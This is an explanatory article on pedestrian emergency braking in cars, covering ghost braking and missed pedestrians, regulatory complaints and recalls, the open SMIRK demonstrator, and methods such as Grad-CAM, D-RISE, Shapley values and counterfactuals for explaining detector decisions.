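# Explaining Pedestrian Emergency Braking to Drivers, Investigators and Regulators

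## What does a pedestrian-braking system do, and who needs it explained?

Pedestrian emergency braking automatically brakes a passenger car when it is about to hit someone on foot. It is one kind of automatic emergency braking, which also reacts to other vehicles ahead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes vehicle safety rules in the United States, proposed in 2023 to make it compulsory. The text of that proposal, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, reports that 6,272 pedestrians died in American motor vehicle crashes in 2019, 17 percent of all deaths in such crashes. In many cars, a neural network finds the person in the camera image. The network learned to do this from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer, so nobody can tell why it classed a given shape as a person just by inspecting the network.

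Sometimes a car brakes when there seems to be no person at all. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11538627* reproduces a complaint to the regulator from the owner of a 2021 Nissan Sentra in Missouri. The car was travelling at about 35 mph on a city street at dusk when the collision alert sounded and a warning symbol lit up. The car then braked to a standstill and shut off the engine. The driver could see no pedestrian, vehicle or obstruction on or beside the road, and no crash followed. Nissan's customer line at first thought the complaint was about anti-lock brakes and said there was no cause for worry because the car was under warranty. The dealer had not yet called back. The owner found similar cases listed on a law firm's website, but no explanation. It is unclear from the account whether the software had detected a person, a vehicle or something else.

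Nissan has a repair for complaints of this kind in Sentras of model years 2020 and 2021. Its dealer bulletin *False Activation of AEB or FCW* (automatic emergency braking or forward collision warning) (2024), first issued in December 2021, applies when a customer reports false braking and the car has stored no related fault codes. The technician then loads new software into the control unit and need not diagnose anything further. Whether the Missouri car qualified depends on a part number that the owner did not give. The condition about fault codes means that a car can brake falsely even when its self-diagnosis finds nothing wrong. There may be no broken part, in which case the cause has to be how the software interpreted the scene.

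Almost every new car sold in the United States can now brake automatically. In 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, brokered a voluntary commitment by 20 carmakers to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95 percent of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 have met the last target, which included heavy pickups and vans rated at up to 10,000 pounds. The commitment sets a low bar and doesn't require pedestrian detection. A system qualifies if, in car-to-car tests at 12 and 25 mph, it cuts speed by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. IIHS, which has tested pedestrian detection since 2019, says today's systems can typically detect pedestrians too, but the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how many cars can. A federal rule requiring pedestrian detection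 takes effect in 2029, or in 2031 if the delay described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* goes through.

### From sensor to brake

Carmakers divide the work differently, but the steps are usually these. Sensors, in most cars a camera, a radar or both, measure the scene ahead many times a second. The detector, a neural network, draws a box around each shape in the image that it classes as a pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score, such as 0.83. Tracking links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the system treats a person who appears in many images as the same person. Prediction extends each track a second or two into the future and compares it with the car's own path. The system responds only if the confidence score is above a set threshold and the time to collision (the distance to the person divided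 by the closing speed) is short enough. It first warns the driver with a sound or a flashing light. If the driver does not brake, or brakes too gently, the car applies the brakes or adds force.

The Sentra both alerted the driver and braked, so something earlier in the system had crossed the threshold. The radar might have picked up a stray reflection, the detector might have scored a shadow as a person, or the system might have predicted that a real object at the kerb would move into the lane. The driver could not tell from the car's behaviour which of these faults had occurred.

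Emergency braking is driver assistance, which means it helps a human who remains responsible for driving. In automated driving, the system drives. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves emergency braking off the scale because it acts only briefly and does not take over any part of the driving on a sustained basis. A simplified SAE chart (2022) puts it at Level 0, next to blind spot warning. Under both classifications, the human is driving before, during and after the intervention.

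Much of the research on explanation concerns automated cars, which do more than an emergency braking system. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, describe the work of such a car as perception, localisation (finding its own position), planning and control. Emergency braking needs perception, a very short forecast and one action. An explanation can reassure or alarm a passenger in an automated car, but the driver of a car with emergency braking may also respond to it with the pedals or steering wheel.

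### Two ways to fail

A pedestrian-braking system can make two kinds of detection error. A false positive, or false alarm, leads to ghost braking, also called phantom braking, in which the car brakes although there is no pedestrian or no danger. In an investigation of Honda vehicles, NHTSA describes the complaint as activation with "no apparent obstruction in the vehicle's path". A false negative, or failure to detect a real danger, leads to a missed pedestrian, a person on a collision course for whom the car does not brake.

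The word "apparent" matters because a driver who sees nobody at dusk may have overlooked someone, and a correct stop for that person would feel, for a second or so, exactly like ghost braking. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11670491* describes a clearer case. A Tesla Model 3 owner reported that the car braked about five times in quick succession at about 70 mph on an interstate, forcing drivers behind to swerve. The system appeared to register a person in front of the car, which the owner traced to a roof strap fluttering slightly in view of the sensors.

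Both failures depend on where the engineers set the threshold. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University blames ghost braking on developers who have not properly set the line between a real object and a false alarm. With a given detector, lowering the threshold misses fewer pedestrians but causes more ghost braking, and raising it does the reverse. The choice is harder because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets 100,000 harmless scenes for every one in which it is about to hit somebody, and that the software brakes wrongly in one of every 10,000 harmless scenes. Even if it catches every real emergency, it will brake for nothing ten times for each time it brakes for a person. A better detector reduces this trade-off but does not remove it, so some ghost braking may result from a threshold that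 the engineers chose deliberately.

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) found that vehicles with pedestrian braking had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, relative to their exposure, than vehicles without it, though there was no difference on unlit roads at night. When a system misses a pedestrian, there is usually an injured person, a damaged car and a police file, whereas ghost braking mostly leaves little evidence beyond a shaken driver.

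### What counts as an explanation

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that gives, in intelligible form, a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. It may be text, speech or a picture. An explanation can come from an interpretable model, whose rules or steps a person can follow without another tool. An example of such a rule is "Brake if the time to collision falls below one second." An explanation can also be post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after an opaque model has given its output. For instance, a heat map over the camera image can mark the regions that most affected the detector's score. A braking system can combine an opaque network near the start of the chain with an interpretable rule at the end.

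Omeiza and colleagues expect interpretable models to make sense mainly to developers, and they doubt that laypeople could follow them quickly. An engineer may be able to trace every step of a braking rule that would mean nothing to the driver, who needs a sentence in ordinary language that explains it.

The other distinction is between a plausible explanation, which sounds right to the person who hears it, and a faithful one, which names what determined the output. "The low sun confused the camera" is a plausible account of a false stop at dusk, but nobody has shown whether it is true for the Sentra. Anyone can test the Tesla owner's account by taking the strap off, driving the same road and seeing whether the braking stops. In *Explainability*, a guide for the car industry, Omeiza and Kunze list changing the input and watching the output as one of the standard checks of faithfulness. They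 also observe that researchers on autonomous driving have mostly assessed explanations through user studies, which measure things like intelligibility, plausibility and trust. Such studies are the right tool for finding out whether people understand an explanation, but they cannot establish that it is true of the machine, and a false explanation that people find convincing could do well in them.

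### Three audiences

Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who may want an automated vehicle explained into three groups: end users; developers and technicians; and regulators, investigators and insurers. Their end users include passengers, pedestrians and an "auxiliary driver", who can take part in the driving and exists mainly at Levels 3 and 4. The list does not include the driver of an ordinary car with emergency braking, so the scheme needs some adapting. For pedestrian braking, the most important audiences are this driver, the people who investigate a collision, and the people who approve the car or monitor it once it is on sale.

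When the car brakes by itself, the driver wants to know what is happening and whether to do anything about it. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) cites a study in which people saw more need for an explanation in near-crash and emergency situations than in ordinary driving, but these situations leave the least time to take one in. Afterwards, the driver wants to know whether the car will do it again. Carmakers have not always answered this well. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of inadvertent braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal operation. That description may have been accurate, but it doesn't help a driver predict when the car will brake again.

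An investigator asks what caused one particular outcome. Omeiza and colleagues retell the Molly problem, a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a girl who is crossing a road alone, and there are no witnesses. Evidence of the cause has to come largely from the vehicle's record of what its sensors registered and which rules it applied. With driver assistance, there is usually a witness at the wheel, but the driver has an interest in the answer and cannot report what the detector scored. The investigator therefore still needs the vehicle's data, along with a record of the driver's braking and steering. No explanation method can work without such data, and it may be missing. In an email that NHTSA (2024) released, the owner of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 described unexplained emergency braking on a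 highway. The dealer checked the data for the approximate time, found nothing and cancelled the appointment. The owner then downloaded the car's telemetry and found that it was blank before, during and just after the braking, but complete for the rest of the day.

A regulator or safety assessor asks whether the system will behave safely across all cars of a type, including on roads where nobody has tested it. Hyundai's recall of 421,078 vehicles in May 2026 shows what an answer can look like. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai attributes sudden braking to camera software that was "conservatively tuned", so that it engaged earlier than drivers expected. The filing concerns distance to other vehicles, but one about pedestrians would take the same form. It gives the number of vehicles, an estimate that 1 percent have the defect, 376 reports, four crashes in which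 a following vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, and a software remedy. It does not explain any of the 376 events individually. Even so, Hyundai took 16 months from opening its investigation to deciding on the recall, including more than five months before its staff first reproduced the braking.

Regulators can also close a case without explaining individual events. NHTSA (2026) closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas this way, noting that reports had fallen from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, that the cars had stayed in their lanes, and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. This is a reasonable judgement about risk across a fleet, but a driver whose car had braked for nothing would learn very little from it.

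Suppose the Sentra had kept a perfect record, which showed that the detector scored a shadow at 0.71 in six successive images, against a threshold of 0.70. An investigator would want all of that, along with the images, the timing and the software version. For a regulator, this would be one incident, and they would need to know how often shadows score above 0.70 across the whole fleet and how many real pedestrians the car would miss if the threshold were raised to 0.75. The numbers would have been useless to the driver. A short message such as "pedestrian detected" would have been quick to read and would have matched the software's output, but it would have sent the driver looking for a person who was not there, while the car stood still at dusk with traffic perhaps coming up behind.

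## Which parts of a braking decision can be read directly?

Carmakers rarely publish the software that decides when to brake, so it is easier to trace a decision from start to finish in an open research system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking demonstrator whose code, trained detector and training images anyone can download. The researchers built it to show what a complete safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) looks like when the system contains a neural network. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. In the simulation, an Audi A4 drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves at a constant speed.

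### One decision, step by step

A braking decision starts when the radar detects an object ahead. A short program then calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their current speed and direction. If the result is four seconds or more, nothing else happens. If it is less, the program sends the latest camera image to the detector. The detector is a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast networks that find and classify objects in a single pass. It splits the image into a grid, and each cell proposes boxes with confidence scores. A box counts as a pedestrian if its score reaches 0.448, and the next program receives only a yes or a no.

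If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the object looks unfamiliar. It compresses a picture to about a thirtieth of its size and then tries to rebuild it. Because it was trained on the same kind of images as the detector, it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK gives it the part of the image inside the detector's box and rejects the object if the average squared difference between original and copy exceeds 0.004. An object that fails once stays rejected, whatever later images contain. Finally, a few handwritten rules test whether the result is physically plausible, for instance that pedestrians do not fly. If the object passes every check, SMIRK applies the brakes at full power. It has no warning stage and no controls for the driver.

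The order of the steps shows one way SMIRK can fail. The software uses the camera only after the radar has reported an object, so the detector never checks for a person the radar has missed.

### When braking has to start

The timing depends on the time to collision (distance ÷ closing speed) and on the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The stopping distance is the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold plus the distance it covers while slowing down. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a person who is standing still. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow it by 9 m/s every second, which needs a dry road, the car travels 4.2 m during the delay and 10.7 m while braking, or 14.9 m in all. At 13.9 m/s it would cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds, so the system must command braking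 at least 1.1 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the person. If it does so later, the car still hits the person, but at a lower speed.

With the same brakes and delay, other speeds give these figures:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest time to collision at which the car can still stop | Distance from the person at SMIRK's four-second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.4 m | 0.8 s | 33 m |
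| 50 km/h | 14.9 m | 1.1 s | 56 m |
| 70 km/h | 26.8 m | 1.4 s | 78 m |

On a wet road that allowed only 5 m/s² of deceleration, the car would need 23.5 m to stop from 50 km/h, and braking would have to start 1.7 seconds before impact.

Four seconds is therefore far more than the car needs. SMIRK brakes fully as soon as its checks agree, so at 50 km/h it would stop about 40 m short of a standing pedestrian. The test results are similar. In one scenario, the car was travelling at 12.9 m/s and came no closer than 36 m to the pedestrian.

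On a real road, drivers would object to a car that braked at full power four seconds before a possible collision, because it would often interrupt them when they were about to deal with the situation themselves. Dozza, Boda and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?* that braking can upset the driver if it comes too early and fail to prevent the collision if it comes too late. They had 94 volunteers drive a simulated car, without automatic braking, through an intersection where a pedestrian crossed. In the trials with the least warning, the pedestrian came into view four seconds before a possible collision, which the researchers considered enough time for drivers to avoid a panic stop. Drivers released the accelerator in 99.8 percent of all trials and braked in 89 percent.

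### What an auditor can check

An auditor can read the threshold rule line by line. Suppose the radar reports an object 50 m ahead and a closing speed of 13.9 m/s. The time to collision is 3.6 seconds, which is below the rule's four-second threshold, so the software must send an image to the detector. If it does not, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line of code.

The auditor can also ask where the numbers came from. Borg and colleagues took the four seconds from an earlier research system and checked it against braking distances. They chose 0.448 because the detector then produced about one false positive per thousand images in the development data set aside for validation. They switched off the check for unfamiliar objects at distances below 10 m because it could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders that close.

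An outsider can also use the formulas to question a test result. In one scenario, a person ran towards the car from 20 m away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s. SMIRK braked but hit the person at 15.99 m/s. With the brakes and delay assumed above, the car would have slowed to about 7 m/s before impact, so the simulated brakes or their timing must have differed from those assumptions.

The detector cannot be checked this way. It has 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. Anyone can open the 14-megabyte file that stores them, but they do not show why a particular image scored 0.44 instead of 0.46. The threshold is 0.448, so that difference decides whether the car brakes. If a real pedestrian scores 0.44, the detector reports no pedestrian and the car drives on. An audit of the rules would find no error, because the rest of the software handled the detector's result correctly.

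Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), gives an example from a real street photograph. A state-of-the-art detector found the pedestrian directly in front of the car, but missed them after Feifel added a light scatter of black and white specks to the image. A braking rule that relied on this detector would not have triggered braking for that pedestrian, whatever the rule's threshold.

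Only part of SMIRK's check for unfamiliar objects can be read directly. Anyone can see that a reconstruction error of 0.005 is above the limit of 0.004, but they can't see what made the image hard to reconstruct. In the final tests on pedestrians and objects within 80 m, the check cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, out of about 158,000 images. All the additional misses were at distances below 50 m, where there is less time to recover from a miss.

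The test images included three human figures that were absent from the training images: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounted for more than 90 percent of the additional misses. The people in the training images all wore casual or business clothes, so his work clothes may well have made him look unfamiliar to the network, but the error score alone is not enough to confirm this. SMIRK still met its target of missing no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 m, and it braked in all 25 test scenarios with a pedestrian, including those with the worker. However, it is worrying that a check meant to reject cones and pyramids also rejected images of a construction worker, because such workers are often on the road.

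The number of false positives also can't be read directly as the number of times braking would have been wrong. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. About half of the 330 false positives were pyramids, which could have caused ghost braking. The others were children in badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right.

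### Why ghost braking is harder to counter

Before building SMIRK, the team rated its two possible failures by severity and by controllability, meaning how well the driver can prevent the harm. They rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as high in severity, because it can also kill, and very low in controllability, because the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

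The difference comes from what the car has already done by the time the driver notices. After a miss, the pedals work as they would in a car without the system, and a driver watching the road can see the pedestrian. In ghost braking, the car is already braking at full force. From 50 km/h, it loses about 32 km/h in the first second and stops after a second and a half, so a driver who takes one second to understand what is happening has almost nothing left to correct. The danger can also come from behind, as in the Hyundai crashes.

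These ratings help explain why the team accepted a check that removed false positives but caused more misses. Their requirements are also stricter about false positives than about misses, allowing the detector to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 m but to produce only one false positive per thousand images.

However, the high controllability rating for a missed pedestrian is questionable. Emergency braking is most useful when the driver has not reacted, perhaps because they were looking at something else. With 1.1 seconds left, such a driver has little chance of stopping in time. The drivers in the study by Dozza and colleagues nearly always responded, but each of them met a crossing pedestrian in 39 trials within about an hour and must have come to expect one. The rating is reasonable for an attentive driver but probably too optimistic for a distracted one, and inspecting the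 software cannot show how many drivers are distracted.

### Detectors built to be readable

The detector is the main obstacle, so some researchers have tried to make it interpretable. One design is the concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described under that name in 2020. The network first scores concepts with ordinary names, such as a pedestrian's head, torso and legs, and a simple final step then computes the decision from those scores alone. If the network scores the legs too low because a parked car hides them, an engineer can correct that score by hand and see whether the decision changes. The engineer still can't see how the network computed the score for legs from the pixels.

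Something close to this exists for pedestrians. The detector proposed in Feifel's thesis compares parts of the image with learned reference points for body parts. In *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts*, Feifel and two co-authors use a network that marks body parts and draws the usual boxes. They trained it partly on synthetic images because labelling enough real ones by hand is slow and expensive. This network is not strictly a bottleneck, because the body parts are an extra output beside the box. It may mark a person's legs correctly but have drawn the box for some other reason.

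The other main design uses prototypes, which are typical examples that the network learns during training. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), describes a version for classifying images. The network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class, measures how similar a new image is to them, and classifies it by the weighted similarities. The prototypes and similarities are also the explanation, which is roughly "this looks like that". *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), which describes an early network of this kind, claims only that people can "partially trace" the path to a classification.

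Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021), in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, applied prototypes to pedestrian detection. Their network turns each small region of a street photograph into a list of 256 numbers. A prototype is also a list of 256 numbers, and the network learns either one or four of them. It then calculates the distance *d* between the region and each prototype and converts it into a similarity:

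similarity = log((*d* + 1) ÷ (*d* + 0.0001))

With natural logarithms, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network rescales the similarities and adds them up with learned weights. If the total is high enough, the network marks the region as the centre of a pedestrian. A separate branch estimates the person's height, and the width of the box is always 0.41 times the height.

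An engineer can therefore see which prototype contributed most to a detection and by how much. When Feifel and colleagues plotted examples from 16 photographs, many of the errors lay in a zone between the prototypes and the background, which gives engineers a place to look for weaknesses. The network was also about as accurate as a comparable opaque one. But Feifel and colleagues acknowledge that the stage that turns the image into lists of numbers "remains non-interpretable", and that stage is a large part of the network. The prototypes are also unnamed lists of numbers, so learning that a shape was close to prototype 3 is of little use unless someone can work out what prototype 3 represents.

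People cannot always interpret a classifier's prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that a prototype is not interpretable if it covers a large area of an image and shows no concept that people recognise, even if its makers call it interpretable. In the experiments, people chose the more interpretable prototype from each pair. These choices could rank the methods but not show whether any of them was good enough, so the researchers added the options "both" and "none".

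Prototypes for predicting what a pedestrian will do next have the same problem. SMIRK assumes that the person will keep moving as before. In *Sparse Prototype Network for Explainable Pedestrian Behavior Prediction*, Feng, Carballo and Takeda (2024) instead train a network on driving videos from Tokyo and Toronto to predict pedestrian behavior, including whether someone will cross. The network has 50 prototypes, and people can inspect each one by looking at the training examples closest to it. One clearly picks out distant crosswalks. Another seems to respond to a patch of shadow. A third mixes the head position of a standing pedestrian with the acceleration of a car that is barely changing speed, and it is hard to say what the two have in common. The paper scores a prototype's clarity by how few examples activate it strongly, which is easy to calculate but does not test whether a person understands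 the prototype.

*PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that builds prototypes into a fast YOLO-type network. It has one prototype per class, plus one for the background, at each of three image scales. At every position in the image, the network compares the local features with the prototypes, and the match determines the class. The comparisons also produce a map of where the image resembles, say, a person, without a separate explanation method. In tests that included photographs taken in poor light, the detector found people more accurately than the ordinary version did.

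The map covers a whole class, so two pedestrians share one map, and it cannot show why the detector found one and missed the other. A different branch of the network places the boxes, and the map does not explain their position, which determines whether a person is in the car's path. The software rescales each map so that its strongest point always has the value 1, so a weak match can look as bright as a strong one.

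A built-in map can also be less faithful than a post hoc one. Xiang and colleagues revealed or removed parts of each image in the order of importance the map gave them and recorded how the detector's confidence changed. A post hoc method called ODAM did better than the built-in maps in these tests on the photographs in poor light. The comparison is somewhat uneven because ODAM makes a separate map for each object.

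### When one network does everything

SMIRK is modular, with separate programs that calculate the time to collision, find the pedestrian and apply the brakes. In an end-to-end system, engineers train a single network as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving command.

In a modular system, engineers have to decide in advance which information each stage passes on, and later stages cannot use the rest. SMIRK's detector, for example, passes on only a yes or a no, so the later steps treat a score of 0.44 exactly like a score of 0.05. A single network could avoid this loss by combining a doubtful shape in the image with a radar echo and a movement towards the road, and braking because the three together suggest danger.

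The separate stages also help engineers locate faults. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the radar reported an object, whether the time to collision fell below four seconds, what score the detector gave and whether the check for unfamiliar objects rejected the person. An end-to-end network need not contain any of these as separate quantities, so the engineer may know only what went in and that no braking command came out. SMIRK's test scenarios would still be useful, because a collision can be observed without looking inside the network. The engineer could also calculate the time to collision from the recorded positions, but the network might have based its decision on something else.

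Engineers can train an end-to-end network to draw boxes around pedestrians as an additional output. These boxes have the same weakness as the body parts in the detector by Feifel and his co-authors, because the network could draw a correct box around a person and still brake, or fail to brake, for an unrelated reason. Engineers can also keep a separate rule that applies the brakes whenever the time to collision gets too short, whatever the large network does. People could read that rule, but it would need its own detector to determine whether the object ahead is a person.

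## What do heat maps, feature scores and counterfactuals reveal about a detection?

Engineers can use post hoc methods to experiment on a trained detector whose workings they cannot read directly. Some methods produce a heat map, also called a saliency map, over the image. Others score each input or produce a counterfactual, an altered image that would have led to a different decision. None of these methods changes the detector, so a carmaker can apply them to software already on the road.

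### Following the gradient

A gradient is the rate at which the network's score would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. Engineers already calculate gradients when they train a network, and they can reuse the calculation to explain it. Selvaraju and colleagues did so in *Grad-CAM* (2016), whose name is short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping. The method works on the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a stack of coarse grids. Each grid has high values wherever the network has found a particular learned pattern. The calculation has four steps:

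1. Choose the score to explain, such as the score for "person", and calculate its gradient with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the gradients within each grid. The average is that grid's weight.
3. At each position, multiply each grid's value by its weight, add up the results and replace any negative total with zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and colour it.

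If a layer has only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position where the grids have the values 2 and 1 gets a heat of 0.8 (0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1). A position with the values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, so it stays blank. The map is coarse because each position covers many pixels. It also describes the effect of small changes, so it does not directly show what would happen if a region disappeared.

Detectors pose a further problem because they produce many boxes for one image. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) tried Grad-CAM on YOLOv3, an earlier model in the same family as SMIRK's detector. The maps highlighted all objects of similar categories rather than only the one in the chosen box. In a street scene, a map meant to explain the detection of a pedestrian in the lane could also highlight someone on the pavement.

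### Covering parts of the image

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a method for detectors that does without gradients. D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) covers random parts of the image and records how well the detection survives. Each mask starts as a small grid, typically 16 by 16, in which every cell has an even chance of being open or closed. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, shifts it by a random amount and blacks out whatever lies under the closed cells. It then runs the detector on the masked photograph and compares every candidate box with the original detection:

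similarity = box overlap × class match × object score

Box overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class match measures how similar the two lists of class probabilities are. The object score is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object, and the method leaves it out for detectors that do not produce one. The highest similarity among the candidates becomes the weight of that mask. After about 5,000 masks, the software multiplies each mask by its weight and adds the results to produce the heat map.

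For example, suppose one mask covers a pedestrian's legs, and the best remaining candidate has an overlap of 0.7, a class match of 0.9 and an object score of 0.8. The mask's weight is their product, 0.50. When another mask covers the head and shoulders, the three values fall to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and the weight is 0.06. The head and shoulders gain much more heat than the legs because they were visible under the first mask.

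D-RISE needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so a carmaker could use it on a supplier's detector without seeing the supplier's code. It can also show that a detector relies on things outside the bounding box. In tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, a detector used the tap to find the sink below it and ski poles to find skis. For people, the upper body mattered most on average. If this is also true of a car's detector, it may be more likely to miss a pedestrian whose head and chest are behind a van door than one whose legs are behind a parked car.

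In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a detector to associate fire hydrants with a blue dot, by putting one at the corner of every box around a hydrant in the training photographs. When they later placed the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE correctly traced the mistake to the dot. A false detection that causes ghost braking is the same kind of error. It has a box, so an engineer who has the image can apply D-RISE to it and see whether the heat map highlights a shadow, a poster or a post.

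### Sharing out the score

Some braking systems combine a camera with a radar, and an engineer may want to know how much each contributed to a detection. One way to measure this is with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. An input's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be added. The SHAP method applies this idea to machine learning.

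Take an invented system whose confidence that there is a pedestrian ahead is 0.10 with neither input, 0.50 with the camera crop alone, 0.20 with the radar motion alone and 0.90 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Camera adds | Radar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Radar first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

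The camera's Shapley value is 0.55 and the radar's is 0.25, which add up to the full rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. The main appeal of Shapley values is that they add up exactly to the total change.

The two scores, 0.55 for the camera and 0.25 for the radar, also don't show how much of the rise in confidence depends on the sensors agreeing. Alone, the camera raises the confidence by 0.40 and the radar by 0.10. The remaining 0.30, more than a third of the rise, appears only when both inputs are present, and the method splits it equally between them. This matters if the radar can lose track of a person standing beside a parked car, because the confidence would then fall from 0.90 to 0.50, a loss of 0.40 rather than 0.25.

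The engineer also has to decide what "without the camera" means. The software might replace the crop with black, grey or a blurred copy, and each choice can give different scores. The number of combinations also doubles with each input. Two inputs have four combinations and twenty have more than a million, so for images the software has to approximate the scores.

*BSED* (2023) describes how to calculate Shapley values for the pixels of a detector's image. Most saliency maps show only what supported a detection, but Shapley values can also be negative, which marks regions that hindered it. This could help explain a weak detection of a pedestrian. If the pedestrian's whole body has small positive values, the detector found little evidence for a person. If the body has high values but a sign behind it has strongly negative ones, the background is the more likely cause.

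### Changing the scene

Heat maps and feature scores show an engineer where the evidence was, but not which property of that region mattered. *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, gives the example of a car that stops at a traffic light. A heat map can mark the light, but it cannot show that the red colour was decisive. With a pedestrian, the decisive property might be clothing, posture or the direction the person is facing.

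A counterfactual explanation looks for a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The software starts from the original image and searches for a new one that keeps this sum as low as possible:

cost = failure to reach the other decision + λ × distance from the original

The number λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. But if the software may alter every pixel freely, it tends to find an adversarial example, a pattern that flips the decision but is too faint for people to see. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. The change must mean something to a person to count as an explanation.

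STEEX therefore searches only among realistic pictures. One network labels every pixel by category, such as road, car or traffic light, and another turns the appearance of each category into a list of numbers. The software adjusts these numbers, and a generator uses them to produce a new picture with the same layout. Users can restrict the changes to chosen categories, for instance to find out how the traffic lights would have to look for the decision to change.

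Because the layout is fixed, STEEX can't move a pedestrian from the road to the pavement. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by representing a scene as up to 40 "blobs", which roughly correspond to objects. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, and a separate list for its appearance. The software can therefore move, restyle, add or remove one object at a time, and the distance term favours changing few of them. OCTET reversed one network's answer about whether the car could go left by moving parked cars closer on that side, or by painting a double line on the road. In a user study, Zemni and colleagues found that such pictures helped people anticipate failures and discover biases. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a cruder variant, in which removing objects from the scene changes the decision from "Stop" to "Go".

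STEEX and OCTET mainly explain networks that classify actions, such as stopping or moving forward, from a whole street scene. Neither was built for pedestrian detectors. Both also work on images only 512 pixels wide. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, the image covers a width of about 58 m at a distance of 50 m, so a person half a metre wide would be only four or five pixels wide. A generator may not be able to repaint such a figure in useful detail.

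A counterfactual is also only one of many possible answers. The same decision might change if the light turned green, the fog cleared or a cyclist disappeared, and the search returns the first small enough change it finds. An engineer who sees only the green light might wrongly conclude that the cyclist had no effect.

### When there is no box to explain

A missed pedestrian is the hardest case to explain. Grad-CAM starts from a score, and D-RISE compares the detector's results on masked images with an original detection. When the detector reports nobody, it supplies no score or detection for these methods to use.

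The solution is to supply the missing box by hand. With D-RISE, an engineer draws a box around the person, labels it "person" and sets its object score to 1. The software then runs as before. For each mask, it looks for the candidate closest to this target, including weak candidates that the detector would normally discard. The map shows which parts of the image, when left visible, bring the detector's output closest to the correct detection.

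Petsiuk and colleagues tried this on a photograph in which the detector had missed a backpack, and the heat map highlighted the straps. The detector had apparently learned to associate straps with backpacks, so the researchers suspect that such errors happen later, for example when the software deletes overlapping boxes. A map that highlights nothing relevant would suggest that the detector never learned the necessary features. If a detector missed a pedestrian, engineers would check the later processing steps in the first case and the training images in the second.

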